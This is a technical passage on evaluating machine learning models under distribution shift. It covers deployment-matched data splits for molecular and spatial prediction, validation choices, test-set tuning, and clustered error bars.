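Measures of overlap and shift show how strict a split is, but the right level of strictness depends on the data the model will meet. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* reasonably counts a split as harder the farther its test set lies from the training data. But the hardest split is right only if the model will face equally unfamiliar examples in use. The alternative is to measure how far the deployment data lie from the training data and choose a split whose test examples lie about as far away. This requires examples of the deployment data but not their labels, so it is often possible before anyone has used the model.

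### Choosing among splits of molecules

Tossou and colleagues proposed this for chemistry in 2024 under the name MOOD, for "molecular out-of-distribution". As Guo and colleagues describe it, MOOD aligns the distances between test and training molecules with those between the deployment library and the training molecules. In outline:

1. Collect molecules of the kind the model will have to judge, such as a supplier's catalogue.
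2. Compute how far each of them lies from the training data.
3. Split the labelled data in several ways, and compute the same distances for each test set.
4. Use the split whose distances best match those of the deployment molecules.

Any measure of the difference between two distributions can score the match. Here is a small example with the Wasserstein distance, where the distance between two molecules is one minus their similarity:

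| | Distances to the nearest training molecule | Wasserstein distance to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment molecules | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | – |
| Random split | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Scaffold split | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Cluster split | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.20 |

The scaffold split wins, although the cluster split is harder. With another catalogue the order could change.

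Tossou and colleagues found that distribution shifts in real use can lower the performance of molecular models by up to 60%, so results from a poorly matched test set can be very misleading. Comparing the test set with the molecules the model will be used on would also test whether UMAP splits are as realistic as Guo and colleagues believe. For some libraries, a milder split might match better.

MOOD has two drawbacks. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues point out that each new deployment requires another round of training and testing. The second drawback is that two sets of molecules can be equally far from the training data and still be very different. A steroid and a short peptide can both lie 0.7 from the nearest training molecule, and a model may predict one much better than the other.

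### The dispute over spatial splits

Map-makers have argued about the same question for years. For example, a researcher measures forest biomass at a few hundred places, trains a model on satellite and climate data, and predicts the biomass everywhere else. To estimate the map's accuracy, most researchers use cross-validation, which divides the measured places into $k$ parts called folds, then for each fold trains a model on the other folds and tests it on that one. Random folds leave many test points close to training points. Spatial cross-validation separates them by holding out whole blocks of land or by dropping all training points within some radius of a test point.

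The choice of validation method can decide whether a map looks useful. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that $R^2$ for a map of forest biomass in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the method.

Many ecologists concluded that the lower figures were the accurate ones. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could compute the real error of any model's predictions. Then they drew 500 training points in each of three patterns (regular, random and clustered), trained a random forest on each set and estimated its root mean squared error in four ways. They repeated this 500 times.

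| Method | Regular or random training points | Clustered training points |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Estimated error too low |
| Spatial folds | Estimated error too high | Estimated error too high |
| Leaving out points within 350 km | Far too high | Far too high |
| New random sample of 500 places | Unbiased | Unbiased |

The spacing of the points explains the first column. If $n$ random points cover an area $A$, the average distance from a place on the map to the nearest point is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$, which is 28 km here. Ten random folds leave 450 points for training, so the average test point is 29 km from the nearest training point, almost the same distance as on the map. The 350 km radius tests the model at distances that hardly ever occur on the map. With clustered points, random folds test the model at distances that are too short, because each test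 point has neighbours in its own cluster while most places on the map have no points nearby.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, positive chance of selection. In a simple random sample, all places have the same chance, and the average squared error at the sampled places is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map. Some test points will lie close to training points, which is appropriate because parts of the map do too. This estimate requires no assumption about how quickly biomass changes with distance.

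This argument is correct, and it settles the matter for anyone who can collect a new sample. Many researchers can't, because the places are remote or the measurements are expensive, so they have to make do with the points they have.

### How kNNDM chooses the folds

*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM). The method takes the coordinates of the training points, the places to predict (or an outline of the area), the number of folds $k$ and a clustering method.

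1. For each place on the map, compute the distance to the nearest training point. For each training point, compute the distance to the nearest other training point.
2. Test whether the training points lie closer to each other than the map's places lie to them. If they don't, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into $q$ clusters by location, for 100 values of $q$ between $k$ and the number of points. Merge each set of clusters into $k$ folds, putting neighbouring clusters in different folds.
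4. For each candidate, compute the distance from every test point to the nearest training point outside its fold. Keep the candidate whose distances best match those of the map.

A few large clusters produce long distances, and many small ones produce distances nearly as short as those of random folds. The method searches between these extremes. It scores each candidate by

$$W=\int \bigl|G_{\text{folds}}(r)-G_{\text{map}}(r)\bigr|\,dr$$

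where $G_{\text{folds}}(r)$ is the share of test points with a training point within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ is the same share for places on the map. $W$ is the area between the two curves, which equals the Wasserstein distance between the two lists of distances, so its unit is kilometres.

To test kNNDM, Linnenbrink and colleagues created a variable for the Iberian Peninsula from real climate data, so they knew its value everywhere. They trained 500 random forests on 100 points each, in five patterns from regular to strongly clustered. kNNDM estimated the errors reliably in all five. Random folds underestimated the error for clustered points, and spatial folds overestimated it in nearly every case. An older version of the method, which leaves out one point at a time, did about as well, but with 4,000 clustered points it took 4.8 days, against 1.2 minutes for kNNDM.

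Linnenbrink and colleagues also tested the idea behind the method, that a better match of distances gives a better estimate of the error, using all the candidate folds, good and bad. $W$ explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated root mean squared error was from the true value. In a second simulation, with biomass across Europe and 5,000 training points, it explained only 28%, and kNNDM underestimated the error when the points were strongly clustered. They suspect that differences in the model's inputs, such as climate, also matter. This seems likely, since two places 300 km apart can have much the same climate, or very different climates if a mountain range lies between them.

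The best match isn't always the best choice either. For strongly clustered points in the first simulation, two folds gave the lowest $W$ but overestimated the error, probably because each model had lost half of its training data. The paper recommends four or five folds in such cases. It also lists situations that kNNDM can't handle well:

- The map covers a region far from all the training points, so no folds can reproduce the distances.
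- The prediction area is unknown, or changes after the test.
- Errors depend on location or direction as well as distance.

### The reply to the objection

In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with two more patterns of training points, one moderately uneven and one confined to a region outside the map. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered points. When the training points lay outside the map, kNNDM and spatial folds both gave estimates that were too optimistic, because no split of the training data can include conditions that exist only in the mapped region.

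For such cases they recommend restricting the claim to the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the model's inputs differ from the training data no more than the test points' inputs did during cross-validation. Within that area, the estimates came closer to the true error. Random folds give a much smaller area than the other methods, so a high score from them may be correct but apply to only a small part of the map.

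The two sides now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate, and Wadoux and colleagues had already found that random folds fail on clustered data. They still disagree about which method is best without such a sample. Two of the reply's three authors also developed kNNDM, so tests by other groups would help. But the case for matching is strong, because it uses random folds where they work and longer distances only where the map requires them.

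### Imitating a date split without dates

In drug discovery, the deployment data often don't exist yet. Splitting by date suits this situation, but most public datasets lack dates. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, used private data to find out what usually changes during a project, then wrote a program that splits undated data so that the training and test sets differ in the same ways.

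The data came from 138 projects at Novartis, with 335 to 6,585 molecules each. The latest 20% of molecules were usually larger, more polar and harder to make than the earliest 80%, and they had fewer benzene rings for their size. In most projects, a larger share of the later molecules was active. The later molecules also resembled each other more than they resembled the earlier ones.

SIMPD looks for splits with these properties by means of a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 500 candidate splits, combines and alters them, and retains the best ones over 300 generations. It has eight targets:

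- Four concern differences between the medians of the test and training sets. Test molecules should have, for example, 3.1 more atoms (not counting hydrogen) and 8.8 fewer benzene rings per 1,000 such atoms.
- Two set the share of active molecules in the training set and in the test set.
- Two concern similarity. Landrum and colleagues define them by adding up the heights of cumulative curves at 100 distances between 0 and 1. Such a sum is about 100 times one minus the average distance. In terms of similarity, a test molecule's nearest neighbour within the test set should therefore have an average similarity above 0.7, and its nearest training molecule should be 0.1 to 0.3 less similar than that.

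The algorithm ends with up to 500 splits, each a different compromise between the targets. SIMPD picks one using a score that gives most weight to the similarity targets.

To test SIMPD, Landrum and colleagues trained random forests on four kinds of split and compared the AUCs with those from the real date splits. Random splits usually gave AUCs that were too high. "Neighbour splits", which put the molecules with the fewest close neighbours in the test set, usually gave AUCs that were too low. SIMPD came closer to the date splits than either, but its AUCs were still too high in most projects.

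The test was also easier for SIMPD than real use would be. The targets came from the same 138 projects, and for each project the program received the shares of active molecules from the true date split, which can't be known without dates. For 99 public datasets from the ChEMBL database, Landrum and colleagues instead aimed for a share of active molecules 11 percentage points higher in the test set than in the training set, the median difference at Novartis. The scores were generally lower than with random splits, as expected, but these datasets had no true date splits for comparison.

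Averaging the scores from random and neighbour splits also came closer to the date-split scores than either did alone. Landrum and colleagues rejected this as ad hoc, which is fair, but it is so simple that any more complicated method ought to beat it clearly. SIMPD is also meant only for projects that improve molecules against a particular target. Tests that a company runs across all its projects, such as solubility, don't show the same trends over time.

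### One set of tests for many uses

A public benchmark serves laboratories with very different molecules, and making a matched split for each of them would take a lot of computing. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues avoid this by measuring performance at several levels of similarity and leaving the weighting until later. Their metric, AU-GOOD, takes three steps:

1. Use CCPart to make a series of splits, each with a strict gap at a different similarity threshold.
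2. Train and test the model on each split. The scores form a curve, which they call the GOOD curve (for "generalisation out-of-distribution").
3. Compute the nearest-training similarity of every deployment example, and sort the results into bins that correspond to the thresholds. The share of examples in each bin is the weight $h_t$ of the score $S_t$ at that threshold:

$$\text{AU-GOOD}=\sum_t h_t\,S_t,\qquad \sum_t h_t=1$$

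Suppose two models have these scores, and two laboratories want to use them:

| Similarity to training data | Model A | Model B | Share at laboratory 1 | Share at laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Laboratory 1 screens unfamiliar compounds and should choose model B, whose weighted score is 0.670, compared with 0.595 for model A. Laboratory 2 works on variants of known molecules and should choose model A, which scores 0.805, compared with 0.705 for model B. A third laboratory could compute its own weights from a list of its molecules without training any models.

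The weights noticeably affected the results in a test on mutagenicity, the tendency of a molecule to damage DNA. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues used a library of known drugs as the deployment data. A nearest-neighbour model did poorly on molecules unlike its training data, but it still came second of four, scoring 0.89 against 0.90 for a random forest, because most of the drugs closely resembled molecules in the training data. The weights hardly mattered in another experiment, where eight protein language models, which turn protein sequences into vectors, ranked in the same order whether the deployment proteins came from humans, yeast, a bacterium or a virus.

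The method assumes that scores rise with similarity, and whether they do depends on the similarity function. No single function was best for all six molecular datasets. For one dataset, on how easily molecules pass through an artificial membrane, no function gave a dependable curve, and Fernández-Díaz and colleagues dropped that dataset from the comparison. It had only 295 negative examples, and most splits put about 200 of them in the test set. They therefore warn against using AU-GOOD on very unbalanced data. They also acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence that its estimates match performance in deployment. In the mapping studies, by contrast, researchers could compare their estimates with a complete map.

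The thresholds may also make the estimate too low, because a test set with a threshold of 0.8 can contain molecules whose nearest training neighbour has a similarity of only 0.3. The score on that set is then used to estimate performance on deployment molecules with a similarity near 0.8, which are probably easier. Scoring each band of similarity separately, as Elangovan and colleagues did for text, avoids this if each band has enough examples.

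### Weighting individual test examples

AU-GOOD's weights are a coarse form of importance weighting, which corrects a score after the test instead of changing the split. Each test example $x_i$ receives a weight that shows how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the test set:

$$w_i=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)},\qquad \hat{R}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

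Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the example. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes using weights proportional to the same kind of ratio to correct for covariate shift. These weights do not correct for concept shift, because when the relation between inputs and labels changes, the old losses are wrong regardless of their weights.

Suppose a test set has 80 familiar molecules, on which the model's error rate is 10%, and 20 unfamiliar ones, on which it is 40%. The unweighted error rate is 16%. If half the molecules in deployment will be unfamiliar, each familiar test molecule gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each unfamiliar one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 25%.

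With more complicated data, the weights can come from a two-sample classifier trained to distinguish test examples from an equal number of unlabelled deployment examples. If the classifier gives a test example a probability $c$ of coming from the deployment data, that example's weight is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on a few examples. If the losses are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average of $n$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The weighted test set is therefore worth as much as an unweighted one with

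$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples, which is called the effective sample size. In the example above it is $100^2/156.25=64$, so the correction costs about a third of the test set. If only 5 of the 100 test molecules were unfamiliar but 95% of the deployment molecules were, it would be 5.5. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on five molecules.

The effective sample size doesn't account for deployment examples that have no counterpart in the test set. Suppose 30% of the deployment molecules contain a metal and no test molecule does. If the test set perfectly represents the other 70%, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, but the result applies only to molecules without metals. If the model's error rate on those is 20%, its overall error rate could be from 14% to 44%. Anyone who reports a weighted score should therefore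 also report how much of the deployment data the test set doesn't cover.

The same idea has had mixed results on maps. In 2022 de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, including all four researchers who wrote the objection to spatial cross-validation, studied clustered samples, and one of their methods gave more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. According to the 2024 paper by Linnenbrink and colleagues, the methods in that study considerably over- or underestimated the true accuracy for some patterns of training points.

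### When the deployment data are unknown

When no deployment examples are available, even unlabelled ones, the designer has to base the split on the claim that the benchmark should test. For models that predict the products of chemical reactions, *Challenging Reaction Prediction Models to Generalize to Novel Chemistry* recommends splitting by document or author to test reactions of a kind that chemists have already explored, by date to test future reactions, and by reaction type to test new kinds of chemistry.

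It also helps to publish a score for each of several levels of similarity to the training set instead of a single overall score, along with the training set or a tool that computes the similarity. Users can then average the scores, weighting each by the share of their own data at that level.

Scores on a random split and a strict one are not safe bounds on real performance. In some of the Novartis projects, the model scored lower on the date split than on both the random and the neighbour split, including some projects where it worked reasonably well.

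Once the model is in use, the best check is to label a random sample of the examples it receives. This applies Wadoux and colleagues' probability sampling to deployment. The sample doesn't have to be large, since with 200 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of less than 3 percentage points.

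## Choosing a validation set and repeating the split

Once the test set matches the deployment data, the designer still has to decide which validation examples to use for choosing the model's settings, since this affects which model is tested. The designer also has to decide how many times to repeat the split, which affects how much of the model's score could be due to chance.

### What each validation set selects for

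When all the data come from one distribution, a random part of the training data makes a good validation set. If the test set comes from a different distribution, the model that does best on data like the training data may not do best on the test set. Suppose setting A gives 90% accuracy on molecules like those in training and 60% on new chemical series, while setting B gives 86% and 68%. A researcher who validates on a random part of the training data will choose A and score 8 points lower than with B on a test set of new series.

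The researcher could instead separate the validation set by the same rule as the test set, for example by giving it its own scaffolds. This would favour B, but it removes whole groups from training, so the models being compared have seen fewer kinds of molecule. Retraining the chosen model on the training and validation sets together restores those molecules, but the best setting for the smaller training set may not be the best for the larger one.

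The validation set may also be shifted in a different direction from the test set. For example, a model might be trained on values from 1 to 2, validated on values near 0 and tested on values near 3. The two held-out sets are equally far from the training data, but a model that extrapolates well to lower values may do badly on higher ones. In some of its experiments, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) avoids this by using a validation set that lies between the training and test sets. A designer can do the same only if they know the direction of the shift.

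When unlabelled deployment examples are available, another option is importance-weighted cross-validation. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this method, which applies importance weights to random validation examples instead of test examples. It still can't help with kinds of example that the validation set lacks.

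### Does a shifted validation set choose better models?

Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, chose validation sets at random even when they made the test set differ from the training data. They argue that building the validation set by the same rule as the test set would add a second shift, between training and validation, which could bias the choice of model. A random validation set represents the training data, so researchers don't tune the model to an artificially skewed sample.

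The argument is incomplete because a random validation set is also biased, favouring models that do well on familiar molecules. Suárez-Barro and colleagues did not compare the two options.

*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* comes close to such a comparison. It reports results for 48 neural networks that were trained with different settings to predict lipophilicity and tested on new scaffolds. The chosen network's average error was 0.656 when the validation set also had new scaffolds and 0.650 when it was chosen at random, a difference within the noise. Picking a network at random would have given 0.681 and 0.673 respectively, so both kinds of validation helped about equally.

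Random validation worked there because the networks ranked in a similar order on the validation and test sets. Across the study's molecular tasks, the rank correlation between validation and test losses was 0.44 to 0.77. It was only 0.01 on one protein task and −0.10 on another, which was split by fitness so that the test variants were fitter than the training variants. The networks that did best on those test variants were typically four times as wide as the chosen ones and had twice the learning rate. Validating on the fittest training variants might have favoured such networks, but the study did not include this test.

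Researchers in domain generalisation, who train models on several domains for use in a new one, encountered the problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks and choosing settings in three ways. The table gives percentage accuracy in the new domain for plain training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model to use features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

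| Validation data | Plain training, all seven datasets | Plain training, without Colored MNIST | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of each training domain | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks far better than plain training if researchers choose its settings on the test domain, but no better if they use the training domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose every method's settings in the same way, none beat plain training by more than one point on average. Many earlier researchers did not report how they chose settings, so some of the progress they reported may have come from tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

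Holding out whole training domains for validation did worse than using a random validation set, but most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and one for validation leaves one for training. Without Colored MNIST, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

A more recent test also found no clear benefit. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used a rule that keeps the 16 of 64 settings that do best on random validation data, then picks the one with the highest and most even scores when each training domain is held out in turn. Zaveri developed the rule on two image benchmarks and tested it on two others, which have 14 test domains in all. The rule gained 0.097 percentage points over random validation alone (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), and did better in five domains and worse in nine.

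All 14 chosen settings had done better on the held-out training domains, so the search had worked, but the advantage often failed to carry over to the test domain. One possible reason is that the settings were chosen using models trained on less data. In a benchmark with four domains, the final model trains on three, but the models used to choose its settings train on only two. The experiment used one pretrained network and short training runs, and its interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss.

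Studies in other fields found similar results. For new combinations of familiar attributes, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that selecting models on a random validation set usually gave better models than selecting them on a held-out combination. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches, another setting did better than the one chosen on familiar data on at least one shifted test set. But the difference was often tiny, and for images of polyps the chosen setting was the best on average over three shifted test sets.

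A random validation set is therefore a sensible default, provided copies and records from the same group stay on the same side of the split. A shifted validation set is worth trying when there are many domains to spare or the direction of the shift is known, as with the protein variants.

### Tuning on the test set

Choosing settings by their test scores is leakage, because the test labels then influence the model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect with 36,000 models on five image and text datasets. They tried 30 settings at a time and compared the setting that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a validation set. Tuning on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 2.81 points. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the increase was less than the standard deviation between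 repeated runs.

Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings, with only 2 of 40 models overtaking a competitor. When only one model at a time was tuned on it, 18 of the 40 overtook a competitor. A comparison is therefore unfair if only some of the models were tuned on the test set.

These datasets had no shift between validation and test, so tuning on the test set could exploit only its random quirks. When there is a shift, tuning on the test set also reveals how the test data differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that choosing settings on the test domain raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 18.4 points and that of plain training on wildlife photographs by 5.5 points. Such results can show how much a better selection method might achieve, but researchers should label them clearly and report them separately from ordinary scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of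 Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, since it is harder to tune a model to all of them at once.

### Training seeds and splits

A score varies for at least two reasons. It depends on random choices made in training, such as the model's initial weights, which are controlled by a number called the seed. It also depends on the split, which determines which examples the model learns from and which it predicts. Repeating the training with new seeds measures only the variation from the random choices in training.

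*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that changing the split caused much more variation in results than changing the initial weights, and recommends several random splits over one fixed test set. To separate the effects of seed and split, *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) first varied the training seed on a fixed split, then the split with a fixed seed. On a dataset of house prices, larger test sets reduced the variation between splits but had little effect on the variation between seeds.

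Suárez-Barro and colleagues used five different test sets for their random and scaffold splits. For their date split and another fixed split, they kept the same test set and trained each model with five seeds, which they called "an equivalent estimate of variability". It isn't equivalent, because if that one test set happens to contain easy molecules, all five scores will be too high, and their close agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

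Scores can vary widely between splits. MSAlign, Krzakala and colleagues' model for identifying molecules from spectra, ranked the correct molecule first for 47.5% of the test spectra in MassSpecGym, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three formula splits. If each test set held a tenth of the spectra, the usual formula for independent examples would give a standard error of only 0.33 points. Three splits give only a rough estimate of the variation, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

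### Repeating a split that has only one solution

Some splitting procedures always return the same split. Others take too much computation to run again, such as MassSpecGym's MCES split, which keeps structurally close molecules together. Krzakala and colleagues therefore tested on it twice, swapping the validation and test sets the second time. The swap requires no new split and makes some difference, because the validation set is used to decide when to stop training and how to combine the model's scores.

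But both versions have the same training set, and two results give little information about the variation. The full model averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Even if the two results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 22 points in each direction.

There are several ways to get more splits:

- **Reassign the groups.** The expensive part of the MCES split is finding the clusters, which has to happen only once. The designer can then keep the largest cluster in training and distribute the smaller ones at random, as long as the sets stay balanced. The same works for scaffolds.
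- **Leave some groups out.** If a program always finds the same best split, remove a random tenth of the groups and run it again. This shows whether the score depends on a few groups, but the splits may be very similar.
- **Move the cut-off.** The designer can repeat a date split with several dates.

Repeated splits reuse the same records, so their scores are not independent. Dividing the standard deviation of 200 scores by $\sqrt{200}$ would make the error bar far too small. It is better to report the standard deviation itself and the number of splits.

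### How groups widen the error bars

Related test examples tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose that each group has $m$ examples, each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and two scores from the same group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a group's average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For independent examples it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of examples by it gives the effective sample size.

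MassSpecGym has about 8 spectra per molecule. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is $1+7\times0.5=4.5$, so 10,000 test spectra carry about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. The standard error is $\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.1$ times as large, rising from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%.

Large groups can produce a large design effect even when the correlation within them is weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1.

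When molecules have different numbers of spectra, $m$ should be an average over spectra, as with the normalised shift. If that average is 19, the design effect is 10, and the 10,000 spectra are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones.

The correlation is usually unknown, but the scores themselves contain the necessary information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which uses only the scores and the groups. For each group $c$, subtract the overall average from every score and add up the differences to get a total $D_c$. With a large number $n$ of examples, the formula then comes to

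$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up instead of cancelling out, which widens the error bar.

A simpler method is to average the scores within each group and treat the averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026) does this for reworded questions about 42 symptoms. For groups of equal size, it gives almost the same error bar as the formula, although the paper calls it conservative. For unequal groups, it changes what the score means, because a molecule with one spectrum counts as much as a molecule with fifty.

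Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to adjust depends on how the data were collected, and that correlation alone is not enough reason. For example, an adjustment is needed when researchers sample groups from a larger population and then sample records within those groups. A benchmark that makes claims about new molecules fits this case because its test molecules represent many others.

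### Resampling whole groups

For most benchmarks, the most practical choice is a bootstrap over groups, which also works for scores that aren't simple averages, such as AUC:

1. Draw groups from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some groups will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the examples of each drawn group and compute the score.
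3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

Comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each resample removes much of the variation that arises because some groups are harder for both models.

The resampled groups should be at least as large as the groups that the split kept together. For an MCES split, this means resampling clusters of molecules, because similar molecules are likely to be similarly difficult. Zaveri also resampled whole test domains, because five training seeds in each of 14 domains do not give 70 independent results.

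With only four or five groups, the bootstrap interval is unreliable however many examples each group contains. The bootstrap also leaves the trained model unchanged, so it misses the variation from training on different data. Measuring that variation requires retraining the model on new splits.

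## How scores and model rankings change with the split

A stricter split can lower benchmark scores and can also change the models' ranking. If every model loses 10 points, a laboratory would still pick the same one but should expect it to perform less well. If a different model ranks first, the laboratory's choice depends on the split.

### How far scores fall

The same kind of split can lower scores by very different amounts. On the blood-brain data, *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* reports that a random forest's AUC fell only from 0.972 with random splits to 0.959 with scaffold splits, averaged over 200 scaffold splits. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) reports a fall of 0.28 for a graph neural network on such data. That network was untuned and was run only once per split, and the only scaffold split used was the official one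 from a public benchmark collection, so chance may explain part of the fall. Readers therefore can't correct a published random-split score by subtracting a fixed amount.

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* compares ten strict splits, using 14 models and eight datasets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules. For each split, the researchers set aside an unfamiliar test set, drew a second, familiar test set at random from the remaining data, and scored every trained model on both. The table shows the fall in AUC from the familiar to the unfamiliar test set, averaged over the models, for the datasets with the smallest and largest falls. The distances are medians, based on each test molecule's five nearest training molecules.

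| Split | Tanimoto distance | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.577 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.610 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| UMAP | 0.705 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.714 | −0.08 | 0.23 |

Ranking the splits by this distance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the fall in AUC, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so a designer can estimate how hard a split is without training any models. The relationship holds only on average, however. On one dataset, about an enzyme that breaks down drugs, the models scored 0.70 on the familiar molecules and 0.77 on the unfamiliar ones that Lo-Hi selected.

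Splitting the molecules by size alone also lowered the scores. AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.11 when the test set was the heaviest fifth of the molecules, and by 0.03 to 0.15 when it was the lightest fifth.

### A test set from the edge of the data

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, made a harder split from ordinary scaffold groups. They described the molecules by their physical and chemical properties, then measured each group's distance $r$ from the centre of the data and its average distance $d$ to the ten nearest groups. Each group's score is the average of its two ranks, scaled from 0 to 1:

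$$q=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{rank}(r)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{rank}(d)$$

The highest-scoring groups, which are remote and have few neighbours, went to the test set. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues made ordinary scaffold splits from the same groups and in the same proportions. These are the results for a small neural network that reads fingerprints:

| Task | Measure | Scaffold split | Frontier split |
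|---|---|---|---|
| Passage into the brain | AUC | 0.879 | 0.409 |
| Absorption in the intestine | AUC | 0.717 | 0.538 |
| Liver injury | AUC | 0.811 | 0.584 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme CYP2D6 | AUPRC | 0.569 | 0.383 |
| Binding to plasma proteins | Mean error | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Solubility | Mean error | 1.37 | 1.92 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better.

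Zheng and colleagues summarise the results as a median rise in error of 87%, where the error of an AUC is one minus the AUC. That figure is sensitive to the method of averaging, and falls to 61% if we calculate the rise from the average scores in the table. The difference comes mainly from the intestine task, whose scores varied so much between scaffold splits (standard deviation 0.161) that averaging them before taking ratios gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

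The network's AUC of 0.409 is worse than chance. The more remote test molecules passed into the brain less often, but the network gave them higher scores. Within bands of similarly remote molecules, its AUC was 0.563, slightly better than chance, so the low overall AUC came from comparing molecules in different bands.

A graph neural network did not make this mistake. Its AUC on the brain task was 0.888 with the scaffold split and 0.659 with the frontier split. The two networks were nearly tied on the scaffold split, so only the frontier split showed that one of them would fail on remote molecules.

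No split was the hardest for every task. The DataSAIL split was harder than the frontier split for predicting intestinal absorption, with an AUC of 0.412, but on the plasma-protein task the error with DataSAIL was 10.4, lower than with the ordinary scaffold split.

### A reversal in identifying molecules

Model rankings change more clearly in the results of Krzakala and colleagues on MassSpecGym. The table gives the share of test spectra for which each model ranked the correct molecule first. The MCES split causes about three times as much shift as the formula split. The MSAlign results exclude score fusion, a step that combines it with other models and with estimates of the molecule's mass.

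| Model | Receives the molecular formula | Formula split | MCES split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAlign | No | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| Emb-Cos | No | 42.7% | 12.6% |
| JESTR | No | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| MIST | Yes | 41.4% | 16.4% |
| FLARE | Yes | 32.8% | 28.4% |
| MVP | Yes | 23.3% | 25.6% |

MSAlign leads on the formula split, but FLARE and MVP overtake it on the MCES split. MVP's score rises by 2.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.4 points across its three formula splits.

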